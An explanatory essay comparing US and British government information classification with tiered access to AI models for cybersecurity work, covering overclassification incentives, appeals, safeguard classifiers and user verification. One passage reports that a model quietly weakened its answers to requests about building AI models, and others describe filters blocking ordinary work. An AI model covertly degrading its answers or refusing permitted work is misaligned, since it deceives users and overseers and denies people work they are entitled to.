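# What government information classification teaches about tiered access to AI

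## How information levels and AI access tiers work

Security classification grades government information by the harm its disclosure could do and restricts each grade to people the government has vetted. The United States has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Access tiers apply a similar idea to artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting a model, or some of its capabilities, to users who meet stated conditions. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such tiers in 2026 for cybersecurity work, where the ability to find a flaw in a computer system helps both the owner who wants to fix it and the intruder who wants to exploit it.

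### The three levels

The rules for US classification come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Barack Obama. It still governed the system in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That office, part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the executive branch. Each level has its own damage test:

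- Confidential covers information whose unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage" to national security.
- Secret covers information whose disclosure could be expected to cause serious damage.
- Top Secret covers information whose disclosure could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage.

In the order, "national security" means the national defence and foreign relations of the United States. The official who classifies information has to decide whether damage would be serious or exceptionally grave, because the order gives no scale for separating the two. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage.

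Officials may classify information only if, in addition to the expected damage, the government owns, produces or controls it and it concerns one of eight subjects, including military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology and the weaknesses of systems and installations. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must leave it unclassified, and if they doubt the level, they must choose the lower one. Nobody can enforce these rules in court, since the order creates no legal rights against the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear weapons information separately.

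### Who may classify and who may read

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials the President designates may make this decision, unless they delegate the power to someone else in writing. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that 19 agencies had 1,661 such delegations in fiscal year 2024: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. An official with authority at one level may also classify information at lower levels.

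Derivative classification means carrying an existing classification into a new document that repeats or summarises the protected information. Cleared staff can generally do this without special delegation. They work from the markings on their sources or from a classification guide, which lists the sensitive elements of a subject and gives the level and duration of classification for each. They are not supposed to reassess the damage that disclosure could cause, so their decisions depend heavily on the guide. The oversight office examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found eight of the nine deficient in some respect. Two did not give a level for every element. Three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user.

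A person must meet three conditions to read a classified document. The government must have found them eligible, which is usually called having a clearance. They must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know, meaning that an authorised government task requires access to that specific information. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret document.

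### One document from creation to release

Suppose an engineer at a US agency writes a report on a weakness in a military radar but has no authority to classify information. If she believes the report needs protection, she must send it to the agency with authority over the subject and protect it until that agency decides whether to classify it. The agency has 30 days to decide.

An original classifier there has to estimate what an adversary could do with the report if it were disclosed, based on its contents and what he knows of the radar. If he settles on Secret, he marks the report with the level, his name or identifier, his office, a reason, and a date or event for declassification. He also marks which portions are secret. If he cannot name an earlier date, the default is ten years, which he may extend to 25. Setting the level too high may keep the report from technicians who could have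 fixed the radar, while setting it too low puts the crews who rely on the radar at risk. Under the White House order, agencies can punish staff both for leaking classified information and for classifying in breach of the rules, with penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. An agency must remove the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of error.

Some months later an analyst summarises the report in a briefing on air defence, which is called derivative classification. She copies the Secret marking, lists her sources and, if their declassification dates differ, uses the one that gives the longest protection. She relies on the source's label, so any mistake in it passes into her briefing. When the Information Security Oversight Office checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024, it found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common fault was a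 missing source list, so the figure mainly reflects careless marking and gives little indication of how many documents carried the wrong level.

Anyone authorised to hold classified information who thinks its level is wrong can challenge it, first within the agency and then before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel consists of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Advisor's staff. In fiscal 2024 it decided one such challenge, from someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but ordered the agency to mark the separate portions in more detail.

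The radar report loses its classification on the date marked on it, unless an official has validly extended the period. Someone outside government can also ask for an earlier review. The agency that classified the report decides, based on evidence of whether disclosure would still do damage, and the appeals panel hears the case if the agency refuses. A mistake here harms the person asking, mostly by making them wait. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 of these appeals, declassifying 20 of 33 documents in full and another 6 in part, and had about 1,200 appeals pending. The report stays Secret even if someone leaks it and a newspaper prints it. Even after declassification, other laws may allow the agency to withhold the text.

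### The parts of an AI access tier

A company can offer the same AI model to different users with different restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted.

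*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for checking the user as well as the request. A question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus harder to stop. A filter that checks only the wording will refuse some honest users and answer some dangerous ones, however strict the company makes it, and a user can always invent a respectable reason for asking. The paper proposes sorting a model's outputs into risk categories and releasing risky outputs only to users whose verified credentials match the category. The proposal is conceptual and leaves open how to verify users and how to define the categories.

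Such a regime has five parts, the first of which is a capability that someone judges dangerous. Anthropic judges its own models, largely from its own tests. In one test, it asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which were not explicitly trained for the task, beat specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2026, the US government has its own classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

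Next comes the safeguard classifier, an automatic filter, usually a separate AI system, that blocks or reroutes dangerous requests. (The name is an unlucky coincidence: it has nothing to do with the officials who classify documents.) For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
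- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (a working method of attack on a flaw), are dangerous but also part of a security professional's ordinary work.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, lean towards defence.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

The filter is meant to block everything in the two upper categories. It also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic uses a "safety margin" that lets through only requests that look clearly safe. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The limits also depend partly on what other widely available models can find. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that those models cannot, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that they can.

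The third part, the check of the user, establishes who is asking and with what authority, which the text of a request cannot show. The next part is monitoring of use. Anthropic said at the June launch that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that the filter had blocked. The last part is withdrawal of access. The company can narrow or end a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also ban an account, and it says a banned user can send an appeal form to its Safeguards team.

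### One borderline request from submission to answer

Suppose a security tester asks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to show whether a flaw in her employer's login software would let an intruder in. The safeguard classifier decides immediately, based only on text. Anthropic explains that the checks on the Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Nothing in that text proves that she works for the company or that it agreed to the test. A demonstration would amount to a small exploit, so the classifier blocks the request.

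She still gets some kind of reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications pass a blocked cybersecurity request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and she sees a notice that the model has changed. Opus 4.8 has its own filters and may also block the request. Software developers who connect to the original model directly have to set up the handover to Opus 4.8 themselves. If they don't, their program receives an empty answer with the category "cyber" and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

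Access restrictions can block quite ordinary work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Anthropic's coding tool in April 2026 to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options of git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool returned an error about "violative cyber content" and a link for requesting an adjustment.

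The tester's employer can now apply for a tier through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An administrator gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, verifies his own identity, describes the team's work and attests to security controls such as multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the tier that covers checking whether flaws are real. Applications for more dangerous work require more proof and take longer. Once the employer has approval and has switched on the tester's access, she resends her request to a model in the programme, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, and should get her demonstration.

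The filter may still block the tester by mistake. In an email, Anthropic (2026) told an approved member to check that the account was the right one and that the approval covered the work, then submit a form so the company's team could review the specific block. A wrong refusal wastes the tester's time and leaves her employer exposed to the flaw for longer. If Anthropic approves an impostor or the filter misses an attack, the harm falls on whoever owns the system that the attacker breaks into.

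### The two kinds of error

Both systems can restrict too much or too little. Overclassification occurs when an official marks information as secret, or at a higher level, when the expected harm does not justify it. The same error in AI access is over-restriction, which means refusing a harmless request or a legitimate user. Restricting too little means leaving harmful information open or giving a dangerous capability to someone who will misuse it.

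When restricting too little leads to harm, it often leaves visible traces. A secret appears in print, or a company finds an intruder in its network, and investigators can work back to the decision that let it happen, though a careful spy may leave no trace. The harm from restricting too much is harder to see because it mostly consists of things that didn't happen. If a technician can't repair a radar because he wasn't allowed to read a report, there is no record that the report would have helped him.

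AI filters record each block, but the record does not show whether the block was a mistake. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure includes both attacks correctly stopped and harmless work interrupted. Users are not always notified when a safeguard intervenes. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, as first released, quietly weakened its answers when it detected requests about building advanced AI models. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after researchers protested and said it would make those interventions visible.

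| Part | Government information | AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Object of control | A piece of information | A capability of a model |
| Test of danger | Expected damage to national security | Expected help to attackers, weighed against use to defenders |
| First decision | Original classifier | AI company |
| Everyday application | Derivative classifiers, using source markings and guides | Safeguard classifier |
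| Check of the person | Clearance and nondisclosure agreement | Verification of identity and organisation |
| Limit on purpose | Need to know | Work permitted in the tier |
| Disputed decisions | The agency, then an interagency panel | The company's own staff |
| Loosening | A set date or event, or a review | Changes to the filter by the company |

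## US security classification: why too much is kept secret

Under White House rules, officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, but the people who oversee the system think officials classify too much. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office, described overclassification to the President in August 2025 as one of several "longstanding systemic issues". The usual explanation is that needless secrecy does very little harm to the official who decides what to classify.

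### The official's calculation

An official who leaves a harmful document unclassified may face an inquiry, a stalled career and the knowledge that somebody got hurt. But officials will probably never hear again about a harmless document they marked Secret, because the people who could have used it don't know it exists.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that disclosing an item would do harm, O the cost to the official of restricting it needlessly, and U the cost to the official of failing to restrict it when it is harmful. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O, since the restriction is needless only if the item is harmless. Leaving the item open has an expected cost of p × U. An official who wants to minimise personal cost therefore restricts when p × U is larger than (1 − p) × O, which rearranges to:

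p > O/(O + U)

If O is 1 and U is 99, the threshold is 1 percent, and the official restricts anything with more than a 1 percent chance of doing harm. Society also loses when a technician or an analyst can't read something useful, so its losses from the two errors are closer in size than the official's. If society loses 20 from a needless restriction and 80 from a harmful disclosure, the right threshold is 20 percent.

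If items' chances of harm are spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent, the official restricts everything above 1 percent, which is 97.5 percent of the items. Society would want only the half above 20 percent restricted.

| Rule | Items restricted | Average cost to society per item | Share of restricted items that would have done no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's threshold (20%) | 50% | 11.0 | 70% |
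| Official's threshold (1%) | 97.5% | 15.5 | 79.5% |
| Restrict everything | 100% | 16.0 | 80% |
| Restrict nothing | 0% | 16.0 | None restricted |

The official's rule is almost as bad for society as restricting every item unread. The official still examines each item and lets a few through, but society loses nearly all the benefit of having someone exercise judgement.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how the chances of harm are really spread. But officials will err toward secrecy as long as their losses are more lopsided than society's, even if they act in good faith. Some also classify to gain attention or hide mistakes. Agencies can punish overclassification, as the White House order allows, but the threat raises O only if officials expect to be caught.

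### How one decision becomes thousands

Original decisions are a tiny share of all classification decisions. In fiscal year 2016, officials made 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, according to National Archives figures republished by Price (2017) in *National Archives*.

Once a classification guide lists a sensor's range as Secret, anyone who mentions the range in a briefing, a budget request or an email has to mark it Secret, even if the original decision was wrong. At the 2016 ratio, ten mistaken original decisions would correspond to about 14,000 mistaken markings. This is only a rough estimate, because staff in 2016 were also copying markings from decisions made years or decades earlier. Correcting the guide fixes the markings on future documents, but old documents keep theirs until someone reviews them.

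A fall in the number of original classification decisions is weak evidence that officials are keeping fewer secrets. Agencies reported 351,150 original decisions in fiscal 2004 and 46,800 in fiscal 2014, then the lowest figure on record, according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Fitzpatrick, who directed the oversight office at the time, attributed part of the fall to agencies revising their classification guides between 2010 and 2012. Once a guide covered a subject, a decision that might have counted as original counted as derivative instead, though the information was still classified.

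FAS noted that derivative decisions had also fallen for two years, so some of the reduction was probably real. But derivative decisions rose by 5 percent in fiscal 2016. Original decisions fell by 27 percent that year and then rose by about half, to 58,501, in fiscal 2017. Swings this big probably result largely from how agencies counted decisions.

Fiscal 2017 is also the last year with government-wide totals. Lauren Harper explains in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that the oversight office stopped reporting them because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent. Email makes counting harder. One agency told inspectors in fiscal 2024 that it had created hundreds of classified documents, but most of them were email replies or forwards.

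Even perfectly accurate totals would count justified and unjustified secrets alike. Aftergood (2006), in *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification*, pointed out that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had no way to determine what fraction of classification decisions were illegitimate. His example of a disputed secret was the total annual intelligence budget. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded that the government should disclose this figure, and the Senate agreed, but the White House and House Republicans blocked the change.

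### Marking errors and needless secrets

The oversight office's inspectors also examine individual documents. In fiscal 2024 they found an error rate of 34 percent, but that figure combines several kinds of error and doesn't measure overclassification. Besides the missing source lists, inspectors found wrong durations and wrong entries for who had classified a document or what it derived from. Of these errors, only a wrong duration directly changes how long the information stays secret.

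Whether a document is marked correctly, for example with a source list, doesn't show whether its contents need to be Secret. A missing source list still does some harm, because a reader who doubts the level can't trace it back to the decision that set it. Inspectors check whether documents are classified at too high or too low a level, but the office published no separate figure for this.

The sample of 161 documents was also small and unusual. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets and created few of their own, and inspectors had trouble finding enough documents to check. The sample is therefore a poor basis for estimates about the agencies that create most secrets.

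The faults in eight of the nine classification guides matter more, because every user of a guide can repeat them. The guides came from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. Besides the missing levels and reasons, two guides lacked a signature or the proper authorising official, and one didn't properly specify when information should be declassified. When a guide leaves the decision to its users, they will tend to restrict information because of the lopsided incentives described above. Even so, these are mostly faults of form, and they don't show how many of the listed secrets deserved protection.

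The same inspections found officials who had the power of original classification but didn't use it. Several at one agency hadn't made a decision in more than a decade. At another, four officials had made none in nearly 15 years, and none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew that the agency had a classification guide. The oversight office thinks that many people with this authority don't need it. Withdrawing it would tidy up the system but would probably do little about overclassification, since officials who don't use the authority aren't creating secrets with it.

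### The estimates that half or more is needless

Claims that half or more of US secrets are needless come from remarks by a few people who had seen many of them. At a House subcommittee hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, suggested under questioning that about half of classification might be excessive. At the same hearing, William Leonard, who then directed the oversight office, said he thought the share was higher. Thomas Kean, the chairman of the 9/11 Commission, said that year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should have been open.

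Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, gave a more extreme estimate. He thought only about a tenth of classification served to protect legitimate secrets. The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan commission on government secrecy, repeated his figure in its 1997 report.

These are all opinions, since none of the four had independent reviewers judge a random sample of documents. Their views still deserve some weight, especially those of Haave and Leonard, who had responsibility for the system and no obvious reason to make it look bad. Kean's experience was narrower, since he had mostly read papers about terrorism and the government's response to it.

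Overclassification is also hard to measure in hindsight. In the worked example, 70 percent of the items that society would be right to restrict would have done no harm, because a 30 percent chance of serious damage can justify secrecy. Under the official's much stricter rule, the share is 79.5 percent. A reviewer who found three-quarters of a set of old secrets harmless could hardly tell from that which rule the official had followed. To measure overclassification, reviewers would have to judge what the official could reasonably have expected at the time and what society lost through the secrecy.

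### Automatic declassification at 25 years

Classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically when they are 25 years old, unless they are exempt. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* explains that agency heads may exempt specific information in nine categories, with the approval of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel.

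Agencies reviewed 102,172,703 pages of historically valuable records in fiscal 2016 and declassified 43,943,600 of them, or 43 percent, according to figures Price republished. These totals cover automatic declassification and two other kinds of review. Agencies released a larger share when someone had asked for a specific record, declassifying 47 percent of those pages in full and another 37 percent in part.

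Old records often contain information from several agencies. A reviewer who finds another agency's information in a record may refer it to that agency for a separate decision. Harper describes cases in which the State Department approves a release and the CIA then insists on secrecy. Each additional reviewer makes release less likely. If three agencies would each release 80 percent of a set of pages, and their objections were independent, all three would agree to release only about 51 percent.

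The Information Security Oversight Office has tried to reduce the number of referrals. In July 2026 Thomas signed new guidance on which historical information reviewers should send to the State Department, according to the office's *ISOO Notices*. Harper wants to go further and let the National Archives declassify other agencies' records once they are 25 years old.

Staffing also limits declassification. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024. Only 390 of them worked on automatic declassification, while 539 handled requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records.

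Some records from the 9/11 Commission are nearly 25 years old. They include a 7,000-word summary of the material on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in presidents' daily intelligence briefings from the three years before the attacks. They also include seventeen interview records, including those of the President and Vice President. The commission wanted the government to release as much of its work as possible.

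The main official advocate for releasing them is the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. The President appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. It can recommend that the President declassify records, but it can't declassify them itself. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board made the two sets of 9/11 records a priority and treated the delay as a symptom of wider faults. It was still pressing for their review shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to its *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026).

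### Challenges from inside the government

Insiders can read a classified document and know its subject, so they are well placed to spot mistakes in its classification level. But they have little to gain from challenging it, because a successful challenge mostly helps other people, while the challenger spends time on it and risks annoying colleagues.

Insiders file few formal challenges to classification, and the number varies widely from year to year. They filed 68 in fiscal 2013, and 12 of them led to changes, FAS reported. A year later they filed 813, and agencies wholly or partly overturned the classification in 453 cases, or 56 percent. The twelvefold jump probably reflects a batch of related cases or a campaign at one agency.

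The 56 percent figure is some of the better evidence of overclassification, because the agencies were admitting their own mistakes. But people challenge markings that look wrong to them, so the error rate among unchallenged documents could be much lower. Even 813 challenges are very few compared with tens of millions of derivative classification decisions a year.

### Appeals and the fifty-year queue

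In fiscal 2024, the interagency panel (ISCAP) ruled on public appeals for 33 documents and released all or part of 26 of them, or 79 percent. In an earlier tally that began in May 1996, the panel had released more information in 64 percent of 1,195 documents, according to FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. In fiscal 2014 alone, it did so in 75 percent of 451 documents.

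The panel's members come from parts of government that have their own secrets, so they are unlikely to be careless with other agencies' secrets. When they repeatedly overrule agencies, it is fair to suspect the agencies are too strict, at least with old records.

In one case decided in fiscal 2024, the panel released in full a set of papers from the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library about US involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had kept them entirely classified for about six decades.

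These release rates aren't representative of classified documents in general. A small group of researchers files most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). These researchers know the panel's record and presumably pick documents they have a good chance of getting released. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), by a writer who had filed appeals himself, says that requesters turn to the panel because they expect a reasonable decision. Agencies have often released the easy material before an appeal begins, which biases the rates downward. The documents are also old, and a decision to release one in 2024 doesn't prove that classifying it in 1961 was wrong.

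Few appellants get a decision quickly. In fiscal 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling because they were ineligible or the appellant had withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. The queue therefore shrank by 24, and with about 1,200 appeals pending, it would take about 50 years to clear at that pace. A total of 58 cases left the queue that year, so a new appellant would wait about 21 years at that rate if cases were handled in strict order.

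Some appeals released in 2026 appear to have taken many years. In August, the Information Security Oversight Office announced that the panel had released 38 documents from the files of an assistant to J. Edgar Hoover, the longtime head of the FBI. The appeal was numbered 2008-026, so it took about 18 years if the number begins with the year of filing, as it appears to. Cases released in March had numbers from 2012 to 2019.

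More than half of the pending appeals reached the panel after an agency had missed a deadline, Thomas wrote in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An agency has a year to answer a request and 180 days to answer an appeal against its refusal. If it misses either deadline, the requester can go straight to the panel, which then has to consider records that the agency may never have ruled on.

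Rules that Thomas signed on August 17, 2026 let the panel send these cases back. The agency then gets another year, or another 180 days, plus 30 days for notification. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) keeps returned cases on the panel's docket, so sending them back doesn't by itself shorten the official queue. The notice sets no penalty for an agency that misses the second deadline. The panel's staff will track the cases, which may embarrass some agencies into answering.

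The same notice requires agencies to update their classification guides after a panel ruling. Under the White House order, agencies were already supposed to consider the panel's decisions, but LLRX found that they largely ignored them, so requesters had to argue the same points again. If agencies comply now, one ruling could change the marking of thousands of later documents. The panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm the updates, and the oversight office's inspectors will check the guides. This is probably the most useful part of the reform, because the panel's 14 decisions a year can have a large effect only if agencies apply them to other documents.

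### The case for caution

An official who withholds a document can still release it later, but the harm from disclosing it can be irreversible. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers President Trump's statement about Bill Pulte, an official in his administration. In it, a former official warns that reckless releases could expose methods of attacking computer systems, damage relations with other countries and get people killed.

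The harm from a release may also be hard to see. A foreign government that learns how the United States reads its messages may quietly change its codes. A lack of known damage is therefore only weak evidence that the release was safe.

For some information, these arguments justify a very low threshold. Failing to protect a document that names a living informant might well harm society 99 times as much as protecting it needlessly. In that case society's threshold is also 1 percent, and the cautious official is right. The same ratio is much less plausible for a budget total, or for most of the tens of millions of derivative decisions made each year.

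The argument from irreversibility also depends on someone actually reversing needless secrecy. Suppose each year of needless secrecy does society 1 unit of harm and a harmful disclosure does 80. If an honest review comes after five years, needless secrecy does 5 units of harm in total, and the formula gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6 percent. If the item stays secret for 50 years, the threshold is 50/130, or about 38 percent. A government that wants its officials to be cautious at the start therefore needs a quick and reliable way to correct them later, which the appeals queue does not provide.

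Secrecy can also damage security. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board argued at a Council on Foreign Relations event in November 2025 that overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the board's annual report. This harm is at least as hard to observe as the harm from a leak. If possible unseen damage is a reason for caution about releasing information, it is also a reason for caution about withholding it.

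### Attempts at repair

Reformers have mostly worked on the guides, the law and the speed of review. Agencies must review all their guides every five years, and the first such review probably contributed to the fall in original decisions by 2014. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, has put its consolidated guide into a searchable online tool for staff. The oversight office also recommends software that fills in markings on classified emails. Both tools should reduce careless mistakes, but staff who correctly follow a guide that is too strict will still classify too much.

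Changing the rules themselves has been harder. Congress largely ignored the Moynihan Commission's advice to set classification rules by law. In 2022, National Security Council staff began working to overhaul the system. By the end of fiscal 2024, they had identified some improvements but produced no new policies.

Harper proposes changing incentives directly, with financial penalties for senior leaders whose agencies habitually overclassify and awards for staff who win good-faith challenges. She would also make each agency spend a tenth of its classification costs on declassification. In the worked example, with U fixed at 99, the harm to the official from a needless restriction would have to rise from 1 to about 25 to raise the threshold to 20 percent, which is far more than a small award or an occasional reprimand would achieve. But an official who feared large penalties might leave something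 harmful open, and nobody can measure overclassification well enough to set the penalties fairly.

The State Department has gone furthest with automation. Its representatives told the board in June 2024 that so many diplomatic cables now come up for declassification that people can't review them all. The department began a trial of AI-assisted review in 2022 and made its first public release from the process in late 2023. By June 2024, the process had covered 450,000 cables.

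The oversight office called the trial a success but gave no accuracy figures. A proper assessment would compare the system with human reviewers on the same cables, showing how often each released something harmful and how often each withheld something harmless. Agreement with reviewers is not enough, because a system trained on their past decisions will tend to reproduce their caution. The public would then get the same answers sooner, which would still be useful for records that now wait decades for any answer.

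Other agencies are following. In July 2025, the CIA showed the board several tools for speeding up its declassification work. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which works with the Pentagon, has been testing AI models on real records to find out which are suitable for declassification.

In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. The Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a related Air Force project, the Automated Classification Management Environment, at its November meeting (*PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*, 2026).

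Using AI to mark new documents is riskier than using it to review old ones, because a marking mistake can spread to everything that later quotes the document, while a review mistake affects only the document reviewed. Software that applies a classification guide consistently will also repeat the guide's errors, so the Pentagon should check its guides before automating their use.

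## Two attempts to simplify the labels: Britain in 2014 and US unclassified information

Better guides and marking software can help officials pick the right level, but they don't change the levels. Britain cut its levels from six to three on a single day in April 2014. In 2010, the United States set out to replace the labels that agencies had invented for sensitive unclassified information with one common system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). By late 2024, only half of US agencies had finished writing a CUI policy.

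### Six British markings become three

The old British scheme ran from Unclassified through Protect, Restricted, Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, reported in *Protecting information across government* (2016) that the government had designed the scheme for paper and that departments applied it inconsistently. The scheme also required specially built computer systems, which were reputed to be expensive, although the government never produced a figure. Francis Maude, the minister in charge of the reform, complained in the Cabinet Office's *Whitehall starts using simpler security classifications* (2014) of a tendency "to over-mark documents rather than to manage risk properly".

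On April 2, 2014, Britain replaced its six levels with three: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The government had announced in *Radical overhaul for Whitehall security* that more than 700,000 civil servants and military personnel would use them. Police forces followed about six months later.

TOP SECRET stayed as it was, and OFFICIAL took in everything that had been Unclassified, Protect or Restricted. Accounts differ on what happened to Confidential. ADS, the defence industry's trade body, told its members in *New government security classification scheme goes live* (2014) that OFFICIAL replaced this level too. The National Audit Office says only parts of Confidential moved down to OFFICIAL, which would leave the rest to move up to SECRET. The auditors are probably right, because the new definitions require officials to reassess each item.

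Britain's allies kept their old levels. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, asked in its note *UK* whether Confidential and Restricted papers would now go up to SECRET, since treaties with NATO and the European Union bound Britain to the old scheme. The new policy required staff to protect foreign information at least as strictly as British information of equivalent classification, so someone still had to work out which levels were equivalent. The auditors later found staff adding extra markings to show the equivalence.

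### Grading by attacker as well as harm

The US levels depend only on how much damage disclosure would do. The British levels in the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* (2013), which took effect in 2014, also depend on who is likely to try to get the information.

| Level | Old markings it replaced | Expected attackers | Harm if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, part of Confidential | Pressure groups, journalists, competent lone hackers, most criminals | Anything from none to damaging |
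| SECRET | Secret, the rest of Confidential | Some states and highly capable crime groups | Serious damage to military forces, or a direct threat to someone's life |
| TOP SECRET | Top Secret | Advanced states willing to spend heavily over long periods | Widespread loss of life, or exceptionally grave damage to military forces |

Information is SECRET only if it needs protection from highly capable attackers and its compromise is likely to cause one of the listed harms. Information that fails either test is OFFICIAL, however much harm it could do.

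Under this design, the people who run computer systems know what they have to defend against, which they couldn't learn from a damage scale. At OFFICIAL, they face roughly the same threats as a large private company, so they can buy ordinary commercial products. The Cabinet Office accepted that foreign intelligence services might still target OFFICIAL information, but decided not to pay for assured protection against them. It described the result as "proportionate not guaranteed protection". Even SECRET systems do not offer assured protection against the most capable states.

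The design's weakness is that some very harmful information doesn't interest capable attackers. In 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions learned that it had been sending out appeal papers with personal details left visible. One set gave a person's address to an ex-partner with a history of domestic violence. This could have led to the person's death, and the ex-partner needed no special capability to get the address. Under the two tests, an address like this belongs at OFFICIAL, the same level as canteen contracts and meeting agendas. Officials also have to guess who would want a document, and most of them know much less about foreign spies than about their own subject.

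### How OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE works

The 2014 policy dealt with this by letting staff mark a "limited subset" of OFFICIAL information as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if its loss, theft or publication could have more damaging consequences than usual. This information stayed at the OFFICIAL level, was kept on the same computers and was open to staff with the same recruitment checks. The marking meant that readers should be stricter about need to know, and departments could add precautions such as double envelopes or registered post. Routine OFFICIAL documents needed no marking.

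Staff could also add a descriptor to identify the kind of sensitive information. The Cabinet Office kept a central list of three: COMMERCIAL, PERSONAL and LOCSEN, the last for information that locally hired staff at overseas posts must not see.

The National Audit Office found that by 2016 some departments were treating OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE as a separate, higher level. The Foreign Office admitted that some of its staff still equated it with the old Restricted marking, and was trying to correct this through training. Knowledge Hub's *Government Security Classification (GSM)*, a listing of the standard for public bodies, has four classes, with OFFICIAL SENSITIVE as the second. Australia's federal policy now recognises a similar label, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, as a security classification, according to the *User Guide* from OVIC, the information commissioner of the state of Victoria.

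In Britain the marking is probably best seen as half a level. It has its own test and handling rules, but it doesn't require a different computer network or a security clearance, which are the expensive parts of moving up to SECRET.

Some pressure for an extra level was predictable, because fewer levels mean more unnecessary protection. Suppose documents are spread evenly on a sensitivity scale from 0 to 100, and every document in a level gets the protection that the most sensitive one needs. The average document then gets about 8 points more protection than it needs with six equal levels, and about 17 points more with three. But three levels produce fewer borderline cases. If officials can judge sensitivity only to within 5 points, half of all documents are too close to a boundary to place reliably under six levels, compared with a fifth under three levels.

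A scheme with fewer levels is easier to apply but fits the documents less well. Britain limited the burden by setting a fairly low standard of protection for OFFICIAL, which left the most sensitive OFFICIAL documents with too little protection. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE partly corrected this but restored one of the boundaries that the reform had removed.

### What the auditors found two years later

Central government had adopted the new levels by 2016, but take-up in the wider public sector was uneven. Senior information risk owners, the officials who answer for information security at board level, were responsible for explaining the new scheme to everyone else. In a 2015 poll, only 44 percent of them said they understood how to work effectively within it.

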